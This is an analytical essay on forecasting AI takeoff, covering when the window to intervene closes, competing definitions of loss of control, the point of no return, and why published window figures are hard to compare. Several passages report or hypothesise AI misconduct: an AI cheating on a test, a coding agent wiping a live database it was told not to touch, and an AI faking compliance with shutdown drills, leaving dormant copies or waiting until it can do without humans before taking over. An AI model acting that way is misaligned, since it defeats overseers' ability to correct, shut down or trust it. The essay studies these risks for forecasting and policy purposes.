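Rivals' influence may run out gradually. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between a leading and a following bloc over 20 years. In runs where self-improving AI made the leader 100 times as rich as the follower, this took about ten years on average. When the follower intervened once the leader was five times as rich, even a policy restricting the leader's chips and infrastructure prevented the 100-fold gap in only 3% to 12% of these runs, depending on how strict it was. The strictest version worked in about 25% when the follower acted earlier. When the gap came from investment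 and experience instead, the same policy worked in 30% to 93% of runs, even after the leader was five times as rich.

The model is better evidence that delay is harmful than that any of these percentages is right. Sytsma had no data for several parameters and gave them wide ranges. The range chosen for one parameter alone made AI's improvements self-reinforcing in roughly five eighths of the simulations. The model also leaves out alliances and AIs that escape control.

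### Can anyone tell when it has closed?

This milestone is hard to use in practice because nobody can be sure an actor has a decisive advantage until it tries to use it. Even with decades of hindsight, readers of *Superintelligence 7* disagreed about whether the United States had one in 1945. One thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had nuclear weapons. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

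The absence of an attack doesn't show that the leader lacks a decisive strategic advantage, either, since it may be holding back out of caution or kindness. A third reader, drawing on Bostrom, suggested that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of world dominance and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI that cared less about risk might accept it.

One answer is to look for the latest point at which the window could close. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review argued that an AI with more than half of world GDP could probably win by brute force, whatever else was true. The window would have closed some time before that. Kokotajlo hoped for better measures and proposed listing the skills, or combinations of skills, that might be enough for a takeover, then finding a way to measure each.

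Sytsma would rather track how a lead develops than wait for it to cross a threshold. Governments could measure how quickly a country puts AI to work, how much it invests in hardware, and how much its AI improves through use. They could then see that a lead had begun to reinforce itself while rivals could still respond. These measures wouldn't give the date when the window closes, but a government that waited for proof of decisive advantage would probably get it too late to act.

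## Closing the window at loss of control or the point of no return

The window can close before anyone is strong enough to dominate the world, and years before anyone sees a takeover. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that this earlier date is the one forecasters should care about.

Kokotajlo's argument started from career advice. If AI will take over soon, a plan that needs many years to produce results is a bad one, because by then it may be too late. It could be too late to help long before AIs take over in the sense most people have in mind, where they firmly hold political power, order humans about and monopolise violence. Kokotajlo concluded that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thought this might happen years before anyone deployed a superhuman AGI.

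In one of his three examples, a company has built a superhuman AGI and keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own AGIs, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. Once they deploy an unaligned AGI, only another unaligned AGI could oppose it. The conquest might take years, but nobody could prevent it any more.

The next example involves many weak, narrow AIs rather than such a powerful system. They spread through the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for making them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power.

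In the last example, AI is good at almost nothing except persuasion. The factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools, and they have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the people who worry about AI may have fallen out with each other or become worse at finding the truth.

Kokotajlo quoted the philosopher Toby Ord making a similar point about existential risks in general. The effects of climate change, for example, come so late that people could pass a point of no return well before the catastrophe. Ord therefore wanted to focus on "the time when you can do something about it".

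The persuasion example is the most difficult for forecasters because the window closes before AI reaches any milestone on the capability ladder. It is also the easiest to compare with recent events. In September 2026, politicians from both American parties reacted to a researcher's warning within days, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that persuasion tools have already made governments ignore the risk.

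### What counts as losing control

The best-known definitions of "loss of control" describe a different event from the point of no return. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) applies the term when nobody controls an AI system any longer and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This includes cases where regaining control is extremely costly but possible, in which people can still change course and the window is therefore open.

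Gruetzemacher (2026) bases the framework in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* on the difference between recoverable and unrecoverable loss of control. When recovery is possible but damaging, governments need plans to contain the AI by cutting off what it depends on, including data centres, networks, factories, robots and electricity. In the worst class of incident, he would accept catastrophic damage from shutting down power grids if that prevented something worse. When recovery is impossible, a response plan is useless, and only preparations made beforehand could have helped.

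The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower bar, referring to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, point out that existing systems arguably meet this definition. A user can't reliably direct an AI that cheats on a test to get a high score, and one company couldn't reliably direct its coding agent, which wiped a live database after the company had told it to change nothing. Neither case meets the definition in the 2025 edition of the international report, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

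Stix and her colleagues looked for common ground in 130 earlier works. They found 40 scenarios that would count as loss of control under at least one of four definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They proposed three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt.

| Definition | What it requires | Timing relative to the point of no return |
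|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Before it, and arguably already here |
| Deviation (Stix and colleagues) | Some harm, fairly easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | Before it |
| Bounded loss of control (Stix and colleagues) | Great damage, which people can contain with difficulty | Before it |
| Bengio and colleagues | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Before it if costly, at or after it if impossible |
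| Strict loss of control (Stix and colleagues) | Maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction | At or after it, perhaps by years |

If the window closes when the EU's definition of loss of control is met, it has arguably closed already, even though people can still influence AI. Using strict loss of control instead might, in theory, keep the window open until everyone is dead. The point of no return falls between bounded and strict loss of control, and none of the three degrees describes it well. One reason is that Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so their graph has no place for a situation that is permanent but has done no harm yet, like Kokotajlo's confined AGI.

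"The Loss of Control Playbook" describes a "state of vulnerability" that comes before loss of control. Society enters it when AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. People can still intervene in this state, so it works better as a warning than as the end of the window.

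In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, as they define it. They based this partly on AI agents reliably failing at longer tasks, which has since become less true.

It also matters who has lost control, and of what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, control comes in degrees, and one group can lose it while another keeps it. For example, a company might be unable to stop its own AI while the government could still cut the power. Chin and colleagues also argue that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. They think AI far below superintelligence could cause that much disruption.

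### When AI can't be stopped and when nobody wants to stop it

Some writers distinguish a hard point of no return from a soft one. At the hard point, AI is powerful enough to prevent people from shutting it down. At the soft point, people could still shut it down but no longer want to, because the economy, the armed forces or their own relationships depend on it.

The date of the hard point depends on people's preparations as well as on the AI. Gruetzemacher argues that even a superintelligence can't get around basic physical and mathematical limits. If people controlled physical switches that could quickly shut down power stations, and if robots needed authorisation that an AI couldn't forge, regaining control would in some cases be extremely difficult rather than impossible. The same AI would then reach the hard point later, or never. He also warns that cutting the power might not be enough,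 because a contained AI could leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and start again once people relaxed.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought the old model back for paying customers because people had liked it so much. This resembled the soft point of no return on a small scale, although OpenAI could still have refused. A government that wanted to switch off the AI running its hospitals and payment systems would face much more serious consequences than disappointed customers.

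*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how society might reach such a point. It argues that AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state through ordinary incentives alone, without a sudden takeover, a hostile AI or any single transformative advance. A firm hands decisions to AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry does the same because the AI's advice is better. Each step makes the next one easier and reversal harder, since fewer people remember how to do the work.

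This goes further than the soft point, because people who have lost their influence may want to change course but no longer have the resources to do it. They would be as stuck as if the AI had resisted, even though it had never refused an order.

Researchers disagree about whether disempowerment belongs under loss of control. Bengio and colleagues call it "passive" loss of control and mostly set it aside. Stix and colleagues leave it out because it is too uncertain for their method, while Gruetzemacher counts it as an accidental loss of control. A window that closes at "loss of control" could therefore include or exclude the whole process, depending on whose definition the forecaster uses.

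*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progresses without interruption. A war, a financial crash or a deliberate pause could give people time to win back some influence, or at least to notice what they were losing.

People who distinguish the hard point from the soft point think the soft point will probably come first and be about as difficult to reverse. That order seems likely if takeoff lasts a decade. If it lasts a year, the hard point could come first, because a company could automate its research and lose control of the result before hospitals and armies depended on AI. The two can also reinforce each other, because a misaligned AI that people depend on gains power with every decision they hand it. In the account Lifland gave AXRP, people may still formally approve what the AIs do by 2030, but they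 have little real power to refuse.

### Can a gradual loss have a date?

One critic of Kokotajlo's post objected that the point of no return depends on what people are able to do, so it isn't a fact about the world in the way that an earthquake is. The critic compared it to catching a falling ball in a net. A net that can stop the ball at up to 20 metres per second has to catch it within about two seconds of its release, while a net that can stop it at up to 40 has about four. We therefore can't say when it becomes too late to catch the ball without knowing which net is being used.

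The critic also thought that influence declines continuously, and that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should believe most of it is already gone. Some would have been lost when OpenAI was founded, and some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work in 1960 to work on alignment. A single date for the point of no return could only approximate this gradual loss.

Kokotajlo's original post had allowed for a gradual loss of influence, and he agreed that the date depends on whose influence is in question. He replied that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of that is gone, however much they had five years ago. Another defender compared it to the last moment when a bomb could still push an asteroid off course. That moment may be hard to calculate, but it is clearly different from the moment of impact,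 and anyone who confuses the two will plan badly.

These answers justify using a date, but measuring from "now" creates a problem if the loss is steady. Suppose people's influence halves every year, and the point of no return comes when a tenth of today's influence is left:

time to the point of no return = log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 years

A forecaster who does this calculation in January 2027 puts the point of no return in the spring of 2030. Repeating it a year later, starting from the influence that remains, gives the spring of 2031. If each forecast resets the starting level this way, the point of no return is always 3.3 years away, however little influence people have left, so forecasters have to use the same starting level every time. If influence collapses within a few weeks, as it might after a bad decision in a fast takeoff, the starting level hardly matters and a single date is a good approximation.

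A different objection applies to the soft point. If people can recover the will to switch AI off, they haven't reached a point of no return. Even if nobody wants to do so today, people might want to next year. Mass unemployment could bring an anti-AI party to power, or an authoritarian leader could change his mind.

Defenders of the soft point reply that they mean a state in which AI, and those who profit from it, have captured institutions so thoroughly that nobody has the independence to govern against them, rather than a temporary lack of interest. This answer is coherent, but it makes the soft point much harder to identify, because a captured government and an uninterested one behave in the same way. A revival of interest also has to come before the hard point. If elections are four years apart and the hard point is one year away, the next election may come too late.

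The last argument accepts that there is a point of no return but places it earlier. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people catch Agent-4 and then decide to keep using it, so that decision looks like the point of no return. If nobody had caught it, the fatal choice might have been an earlier one, such as spending too little computing power on checking whether the AI was aligned. The date could be moved back further still. One commenter, half joking, proposed 1837, citing Charles Babbage's plans for a mechanical computer.

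Causing a disaster is different from making it unavoidable. A company that skimps on its checks in June can still run better ones in July, so the window stays open after the mistake. But someone has to think of running them, so the definition of the window depends on what we mean by what people "could" do. If "could" includes everything physically possible, the window almost never closes, because a researcher could always type out the code for a perfectly safe AI. If it includes only what people would actually think of doing, the window may close at the first careless decision. A sensible definition covers what people could do with the knowledge they have or could reasonably get.

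### Windows of zero or negative length

The point of no return may come at the same time as the opening milestone or before it. Subtracting the opening date from the closing date then gives a window of zero in the first case and a negative window in the second.

For example, *AI 2027* puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, which we treat as December in this calculation. Some readers put it earlier, at the committee's October vote to keep using Agent-4.

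| Opening milestone | Point of no return in December 2027 | Point of no return in October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| SC (March 2027) | 9 months | 7 months |
| Leak to the press (October 2027) | 2 months | 0 months |
| SIAR (November 2027) | 1 month | −1 month |
| ASI (December 2027) | 0 months | −2 months |
| The AI kills almost everyone (mid-2030) | About −30 months | About −32 months |

A window of −2 months means that anyone who waited for ASI before acting started two months too late, though people may have had a chance to intervene earlier. A government that waited for an open attack would be about two and a half years late, even if it responded within hours.

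Kokotajlo's career advice is also about negative windows. If someone starts a five-year degree in September 2026, hoping to work on AI risk afterwards, and the point of no return comes in September 2029, the window for using the degree is −2 years.

A negative window is easy to miss because the usual milestones still arrive in the usual order. If persuasion tools had made intervention hopeless before an SC existed, the April 2025 forecast would still give 13 months from SC to ASI, even though people could do nothing useful in that time.

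### Why the date is clear only afterwards

Someone could test for the milestones in AI research, but dating the point of no return requires knowing what would have happened if people had tried to intervene. A successful intervention proves that the window was still open. A failed one suggests that the window had closed, but it doesn't show when, and the attempt may just have been a bad one. If nobody tries, there is very little evidence either way.

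A misaligned AI would have reasons to wait, and in *AI 2027* it waits until it can survive without humans. Lifland told AXRP that the main risk of waiting is that people take back control, which the AI knows is extremely unlikely. Some people argue that the AI would hurry because each year of delay puts a few more galaxies out of reach, but Lifland thinks the loss is too small a share of what the AI could have to matter. He also considered the risk of freak events during the wait, such as a solar flare or an asteroid. He conceded that it may be a bit odd for an AI to be so sure of its control over humans yet so unsure that it could manage without them.

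He also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, since keeping them alive would take few of its resources. If it let them live, there might never be an attack for historians to work backwards from.

Testing the AI wouldn't settle whether humans could still shut it down. A company could hold regular shutdown drills, but an AI that recognised a drill could comply and resist only a real shutdown. According to Bengio and colleagues, models already identify many evaluations as tests. A successful drill would therefore be only mildly reassuring, though a failed one would be alarming.

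Even an open struggle might be hard to recognise. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Paul Christiano described how an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people couldn't tell whether the trouble came from the AI itself or from a government or technology company abusing AI. The people whose support the government needed might decide that they had to stop the government instead.

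There is more evidence for the soft point, when people stop wanting to shut AI down. Officials could estimate each year how long hospitals, power grids and payment systems would run without AI. The estimates would show whether a shutdown was becoming more disruptive, though they wouldn't give the date of the soft point. Kulveit and colleagues likewise want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing.

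### Christiano's three years

The lecture Gibbs reported was one of three Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. He opened the series by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He said that if AI development continues as fast as possible, the odds are "something like a coin flip".

Whether the window is three years long depends on what happens at the end of those years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it.

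By the time AIs call the shots in this sense, people have already passed the point of no return, perhaps long before. So its probability must be at least as high:

chance of the point of no return by November 2029 ≥ chance of takeover by November 2029 ≈ 50%

The three years also include the time between the point of no return and the takeover, when it is too late to intervene. Suppose the takeover happened in November 2029. People would have had two and a half years from the lecture to prevent it if the point of no return came six months before the takeover, but only one year if it came two years before.

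News coverage blurred the end event further. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) presented the lectures as a warning about AI "outsmarting human control" within three years, which could happen well before a takeover. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) led with the risk of a takeover, but within one year. The 10% also appears in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview whose subtitle refers to AIs "that can overthrow the government", a capability they might not use for years, if ever.

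In that interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the chance of a takeover in the same year at roughly 10%. He also thought people would quite likely lose control of their AIs at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. Of these three events, loss of control is the closest to the point of no return.

Christiano described another way for the window to close, similar to Kokotajlo's example of the confined AGI. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, Patel explains, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. The window might then close on the day of the theft, while every AI involved was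 still following instructions, and the companies might not discover the theft until later.

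## Why published window figures are hard to compare

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a median of 13 months for takeoff. Early in 2026, Lifland told the AXRP podcast that his median was two years, and by October the median among Metaculus forecasters was 28 months. Each window starts at a different milestone, so the increase doesn't show that the window is getting longer. The first starts at the superhuman coder (SC), the second at the automated coder (AC), and the third at what Metaculus calls weakly general AI. The 13-month figure also assumes that the company gets no new chips, and the median on the Metaculus question has fallen by a third since late 2024.

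A reader can repair some of these mismatches with a little arithmetic. Others would take information that the forecasters haven't published.

### Different tests under similar names

"Superhuman coder" (SC) and "automated coder" (AC) both name the point where AI takes over coding, but their full definitions differ considerably. AI Futures Project wrote the AC definition in December 2025.

| | SC (April 2025) | AC (December 2025) |
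|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | The coding tasks in AI research | All the coding at an AI company |
| Whom it must match | The company's best coder, and other top coders with different specialities | The company's whole coding staff, working without AI |
| Speed | 30 times the best coder's | No separate requirement |
| Number of agents | 30 for every human researcher | No separate requirement |
| Share of the company's computing power | 5% | 5% |
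| Size of company used as the yardstick | The headcount projected in 2025 for a company that automates nothing | The company as it is today |

The last row prevents a company from getting closer to SC by firing some of its researchers, which it could do if the definition counted only the researchers it still employed.

AC is a much easier milestone to reach than SC, so a window that starts at AC is longer. The AI Futures Model gives a rough idea of the effect. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 38% chance that takeoff from SC to ASI is at least as fast as the April median of about a year, but only a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI within a year. Both figures use the same model and settings, so most of the difference comes from the earlier start.

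The change of milestone also hides part of the change in Lifland's forecast. His median for SC was 2030 in April 2025, and his median for AC was mid-2032 in December. Those dates are about two years apart, but AC should come before SC, so his forecast for the same milestone slipped by more than that.

The definition of SAR no longer requires the 30 copies or the 30-fold speed, though the name is the same and the AI must now do its share of the research on 1% of the company's computing power. The definition of ASI also changed, which is easy to miss. The doubled margin that defines it depends on the gap between the best professional and the median one. In December, "the median professional" came to mean the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, had trained for the job.

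Real programmers are presumably better than that, because people tend to choose work they are good at. The distance from the median to the best is therefore greater under the new definition, and an ASI has to clear twice that distance. But the new test is easier in another way, because it covers 95% of remote jobs rather than every cognitive task. It isn't obvious which change matters more. A forecaster whose view of the technology hadn't changed could still have published a different window from SAR to ASI in December than in April.

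Even a page of definitions can leave the scope of a milestone unclear. One critic of the April forecast had argued that bottlenecks would slow AI research down. The critic was startled when another commenter said that an SAR would need to be better than humans at basically everything except vision, a claim the commenter later softened with "probably". The critic conceded that the bottleneck argument rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. One of the forecast's authors replied that SAR covers whatever researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to make AI better at AI research, apart from collecting data. The author admitted not putting much effort into drawing the boundary, but thought it mattered less than the critic supposed because research taste carries over between fields.

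The length of the window between SAR and TED-AI depends on which skills SAR covers. If it covers only the skills of AI research, SAR could come long before an AI that rivals top lawyers and architects. If it covers nearly everything except vision, then most of what separates the two milestones is vision, which TED-AI certainly includes. A reader of AI Futures Project's spring update asked whether a TED-AI would have to equal an expert mechanical engineer at designing a complex machine with hundreds of parts, and the answer was yes. Two forecasters who agreed about every technical question but defined SAR differently could therefore put this window at a few months and at several years.

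"Full automation" is no clearer. In METR's simpler model, the share of AI research that AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a window defined to end at full automation would never close. METR therefore reports the date of 99% automation. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding crosses 100% at a definite date because it levels off at 105%, a number METR finds somewhat arbitrary. METR's model also treats coding and research taste as a single skill, so Thomas Kwa, who created it, regards it as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, not of how fast takeoff goes afterwards. Its date of 2032 could mark the start of a window, but the model can't be used to estimate the window's length.

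Davidson's starting point from 2023 has a subtler problem, which is that he counted tasks by their economic value, and a task loses value when machines make it cheap. A reviewer of Davidson's report gives machine translation as an example in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. If AI does a tenth of the economy's work so cheaply that nobody pays much for it, that work shrinks to far less than a tenth by value, so AI's success lowers its measured share. The reviewer suggested redoing the analysis with task values from 2000 or 2010. The reviewer also asked Davidson to be clear and consistent about where takeoff starts, after finding that one part of the report measured takeoff speed by the time between doublings, while most of the report used another definition.

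### Why median dates don't subtract

Subtracting a forecaster's median date for the opening milestone from the median date for the closing one can give a longer window than the forecaster's median for the time between them. Lifland warned AXRP's listeners against this calculation. His median dates for AC and TED-AI were 2032 and 2035, three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. His median date for superintelligence was 2036, four years after AC, but his median for the time from AC to superintelligence was two years.

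Lifland's statements are consistent. He attributed the apparent contradiction to adding two long-tailed distributions, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose AC is equally likely to arrive at the start of 2028, 2031 or 2040, and the gap from AC to TED-AI is equally likely to be six months, one year or ten years, whenever AC arrives. That gives nine equally likely combinations, each with a date for TED-AI.

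| | Gap of 6 months | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC in 2028 | mid-2028 | 2029 | 2038 |
| AC in 2031 | mid-2031 | 2032 | 2041 |
| AC in 2040 | mid-2040 | 2041 | 2050 |

In order, the nine dates are mid-2028, 2029, mid-2031, 2032, 2038, mid-2040, 2041, 2041 and 2050. The median is the fifth, 2038. The median date for AC is 2031. So:

difference between the median dates = 2038 − 2031 = 7 years

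median gap = 1 year

Of the nine takeoffs in the example, six last a year or less and three last ten years. None lasts seven years, which is the gap between the median dates for AC and TED-AI, because the two medians come from different cases. The median TED-AI date comes from a case in which AC arrives early and takeoff is slow, while the median AC date comes from three quite different cases. A government that planned for seven years would have far too little time in six of the nine cases.

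Subtracting one average date from another does give the average gap. The average date is 2033 for AC and late 2036 for TED-AI, so the average gap is three years and ten months. But a few very slow takeoffs can dominate an average. In the April 2025 forecast, more than a tenth of the simulations don't reach ASI before 2100, so the average would be a poor guide to the cases where time is short.

The size of the error also depends on whether fast takeoffs tend to follow early AC arrivals. If the shortest gap always follows the earliest AC and the longest gap follows the latest, TED-AI arrives in mid-2028, 2032 or 2050. Its median is then 2032, one year after the median for AC, so subtracting the medians gives the correct gap. If the longest gap follows the earliest AC and the shortest gap follows the latest, the difference between the medians is seven years again.

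In the AI Futures Model, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together. Takeoff accelerates at least as sharply as in the April 2025 forecast in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that reach SC in 2027. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right, because he thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast given the vast computing power that would have accumulated by then. If the model is right, anyone preparing for an AC in 2027 should expect a shorter window than the overall median, though perhaps a longer one if Kokotajlo's suspicion is right. Two median dates aren't enough to tell which is the case, so forecasters have to publish the gap itself, as Lifland did.

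When the opening date is fixed, subtracting it from the median closing date gives the median window. Every simulated takeoff in the April 2025 forecast starts with SC in March 2027, so its 13 months from SC to ASI is a median window. The date of SAR varies between simulations, so the nine months between the median dates for SAR and ASI is not necessarily the median time between them.

Readers can also misinterpret Lifland's figures because his own forecasts differ from his model's. In January 2026, he explained that he puts AC about 1.5 years later than the model does, and TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier. A reader can take both dates from the model, both from Lifland, or one from each.

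| Dates used (January 2026) | AC | TED-AI | Apparent window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the model | About the start of 2031 | Mid-2036 | 5.5 years |
| AC from the model, TED-AI from Lifland | About the start of 2031 | January 2035 | 4 years |
| AC from Lifland, TED-AI from the model | Mid-2032 | Mid-2036 | 4 years |
| Both from Lifland | Mid-2032 | January 2035 | 2.5 years |

None of these is close to the 1.25 years that he actually expected. (He rounded the last row up to three years on the podcast.)

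### Modes, medians and median settings

Newspapers mixed up three statistics when they covered AI Futures Project's new model. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and several other papers ran similar stories. In January 2026 the group published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which explains how the three statistics differ.

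The mode is the most likely year for a milestone. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. The third statistic is the date a model produces when someone sets every input to its median and runs the model once. For milestones that might arrive soon or might take decades, the mode usually comes before the median, because the long tail of late dates moves the median later but not the mode.

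2027 was a mode. The articles compared it with medians, or with a run at median settings. For Kokotajlo's forecast of AGI, the choice makes this much difference:

| Comparison | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |

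Kokotajlo had changed his mind, and the newspapers were right to report it. But more than a quarter of the delay in the last row comes from switching statistics.

Some articles also attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo, who is better known. The model's website opened with Lifland's settings, which were labeled as his beside the graphs. At the time, the two forecasters' medians for TED-AI were about four years apart. AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame because it hadn't shown its new modes or its old medians prominently, and it switched the website to Kokotajlo's settings.

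A mistake like this can affect both the start and the end of a window. Someone who took AC from Kokotajlo (2029) and superintelligence from Lifland (2036) would get a window of seven years, while Lifland's own median was two years.

Runs at median settings are the hardest of the three to interpret, because setting every input to its median may not give the model's median output. In the April 2025 forecast, for example, the median lengths of the three steps add up to nine months, but the median takeoff takes 13. One slow step is enough to make a takeoff slow, and any of the three could be slow. Davidson's reviewer raised a similar worry about sensitivity tests, which usually change one input and hold the rest at their defaults. The results can mislead if that input's effect depends on the values of the other inputs.

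The correction also mixes two milestones. It lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI going back to 2018, which the group plotted as a graph. Kokotajlo's entry for November 2020 is 2030, but the sentence quoted for it gives a 50% chance of reaching the point of no return by 2030. He thought that point might come years before AGI, so his median for AGI may have been later than 2030.

Other entries on the graph come from forecasts about "the intelligence explosion", about AI that could automate 99% of today's fully remote jobs, and, in Lifland's case, about "transformative AI". The 2018 entry of 2070 is a guess at the median that would fit a 30% chance by 2040. Where a forecast named only a year, the graph uses the middle of that year.

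The post quotes its evidence for most entries, so readers can check them. An error of a year or two hardly matters for the post's purpose, which was to show that Kokotajlo's expectations had moved from 2070 to around 2030, but it matters a lot when measuring a window. Someone who used the list to calculate the time between AGI and the point of no return in Kokotajlo's 2020 forecast would get zero, because the list gives one date for both.

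### Forecasts about different worlds

Two forecasters can use the same milestones and the same statistic and still disagree because they assume different conditions. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* (April 2025), which estimated when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive, assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, no serious supply chain disruption, and no catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war. The takeoff forecast published with it also assumed a fixed arrival date for SC and constant training compute.

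Assuming a fixed date for SC makes it possible to calculate the window by subtraction, but the result applies only to worlds where SC arrives at about that time. Assuming constant compute, as the April forecast does, mostly lengthens the slow takeoffs. Its successors let compute grow, so they could report the same median as the April forecast but a different probability of a 20-year takeoff.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project adopted a rule that its forecasts should assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The rule is sensible, because without it readers can't tell whether a forecaster expects difficult engineering or strict laws. But the earlier figures are still hard to interpret, since the group's documents had implied that all its forecasters were allowing for slowdowns. Lifland's figures of 1.25 and two years date from that period, and readers can't be sure whether they allow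 for slowdowns.

A forecast that assumes no intervention is the right kind for working out how soon people must act, but not for predicting how long takeoff will actually last. If AC arrived in 2027, governments cut the supply of chips, and ASI came in 2035, the two-year median would be neither refuted nor confirmed.

As a remedy, Sarma and colleagues propose in the RAND report that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how the path of AI would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. An official could then compare two windows from the same forecaster, one with a chip restriction and one without, to see how much time the restriction would add, which a single figure for the default world can't show, however accurate it is.

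### What forecasting platforms and surveys say

Metaculus is one of the few places where many people forecast the gap directly, which avoids the subtraction problem. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asked Metaculus users how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI would arrive.

| Date | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
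| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12.1 to 141.6 months | 283 |
| October 2025 | 32.6 months | Not shown | 332 |
| October 2026 | 28.1 months | 8.5 to 117 months | 357 |

The crowd has come to expect a faster takeoff, while AI Futures Project moved from 13 months to about two years. The two figures are now fairly close, but that doesn't mean they agree, because a weakly general AI isn't an AC. The crowd also wasn't asked to assume that nobody slows AI down, so a forecaster who expects a treaty or a war should give a longer time.

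The ranges are also hard to compare because they cover different shares of each forecast. The Metaculus range of 8.5 to 117 months covers the middle half, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's range of three months to more than 70 years is an 80% interval. The Metaculus range is narrower partly because it leaves out more of the forecast, including the quarter that lies above 117 months. In November 2024, casens's question had almost 11% of its probability on gaps of more than 50 years.

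The choice of closing milestone affects the figures too. In October 2025, a companion question about a superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions, had a median of 22.4 months, ten months shorter than the median for superintelligent AI. That order makes sense if answering questions is the easier achievement. But the oracle forecast also gave a 25% chance of more than 159 months, a higher figure than the equivalent for superintelligent AI in either 2024 or 2026, which is odd if any superintelligent AI could also serve as an oracle. Only 240 people had answered the oracle question, and some of the difference between the two medians may arise because different people answered each question.

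Anyone who tries to combine Metaculus' questions soon gets a strange result. In October 2026, the median date for weakly general AI was September 2027 and the median date for general AI, a harder test, was November 2030. Adding the median gap to the first date gives:

September 2027 + 28 months = January 2030

Superintelligence would then arrive ten months before general AI. The most likely explanation is again that medians can't simply be added. In the toy example, adding the median gap to the median date of AC gives 2032, but the true median for TED-AI is 2038. It probably also matters that about 1,900 people had forecast general AI and only 357 had forecast the gap.

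Expert surveys are less useful for this purpose. In the one that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for the full automation of labour is 69 years after the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. This gap doesn't show that the experts expect a very slow takeoff, because full automation depends on employers adopting AI as well as on what AI can do, and because subtracting one median from another is as unreliable here as it is elsewhere.

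The difference is also unstable. In the previous survey, the two medians were 2060 and 2164, so the apparent window shrank from 104 years to 69 between surveys. Sarma and colleagues add that the framing of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. An error of that size would be far larger than any window measured in months. AI Futures Project describes one such framing effect, in which experts give very different forecasts when asked for the chance of a milestone by a certain year than when asked for the year in which that chance reaches a certain level.

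### The main figures side by side

The last column of the table below shows which rows can be fairly compared and which can be converted. Two rows are comparable if they differ in only one important respect, such as the forecaster or the closing milestone. A row is convertible if another published figure can be used to move one of its milestones.

For example, a reader can use Kokotajlo's estimate of about 21 months from a coding uplift of 2 to AC to move the start of Lifland's windows. Even that conversion is rough, because it adds a calculation at one person's median settings to another person's median gap. Only *AI 2027* can be converted exactly, because it is a story in which every event has a date. No other window matches Cotra's crunch time exactly, though the stretch from SAR to ASI comes close.

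| Source and date | Opens at | Closes at | Statistic | Conditions | Length | Compare or convert |
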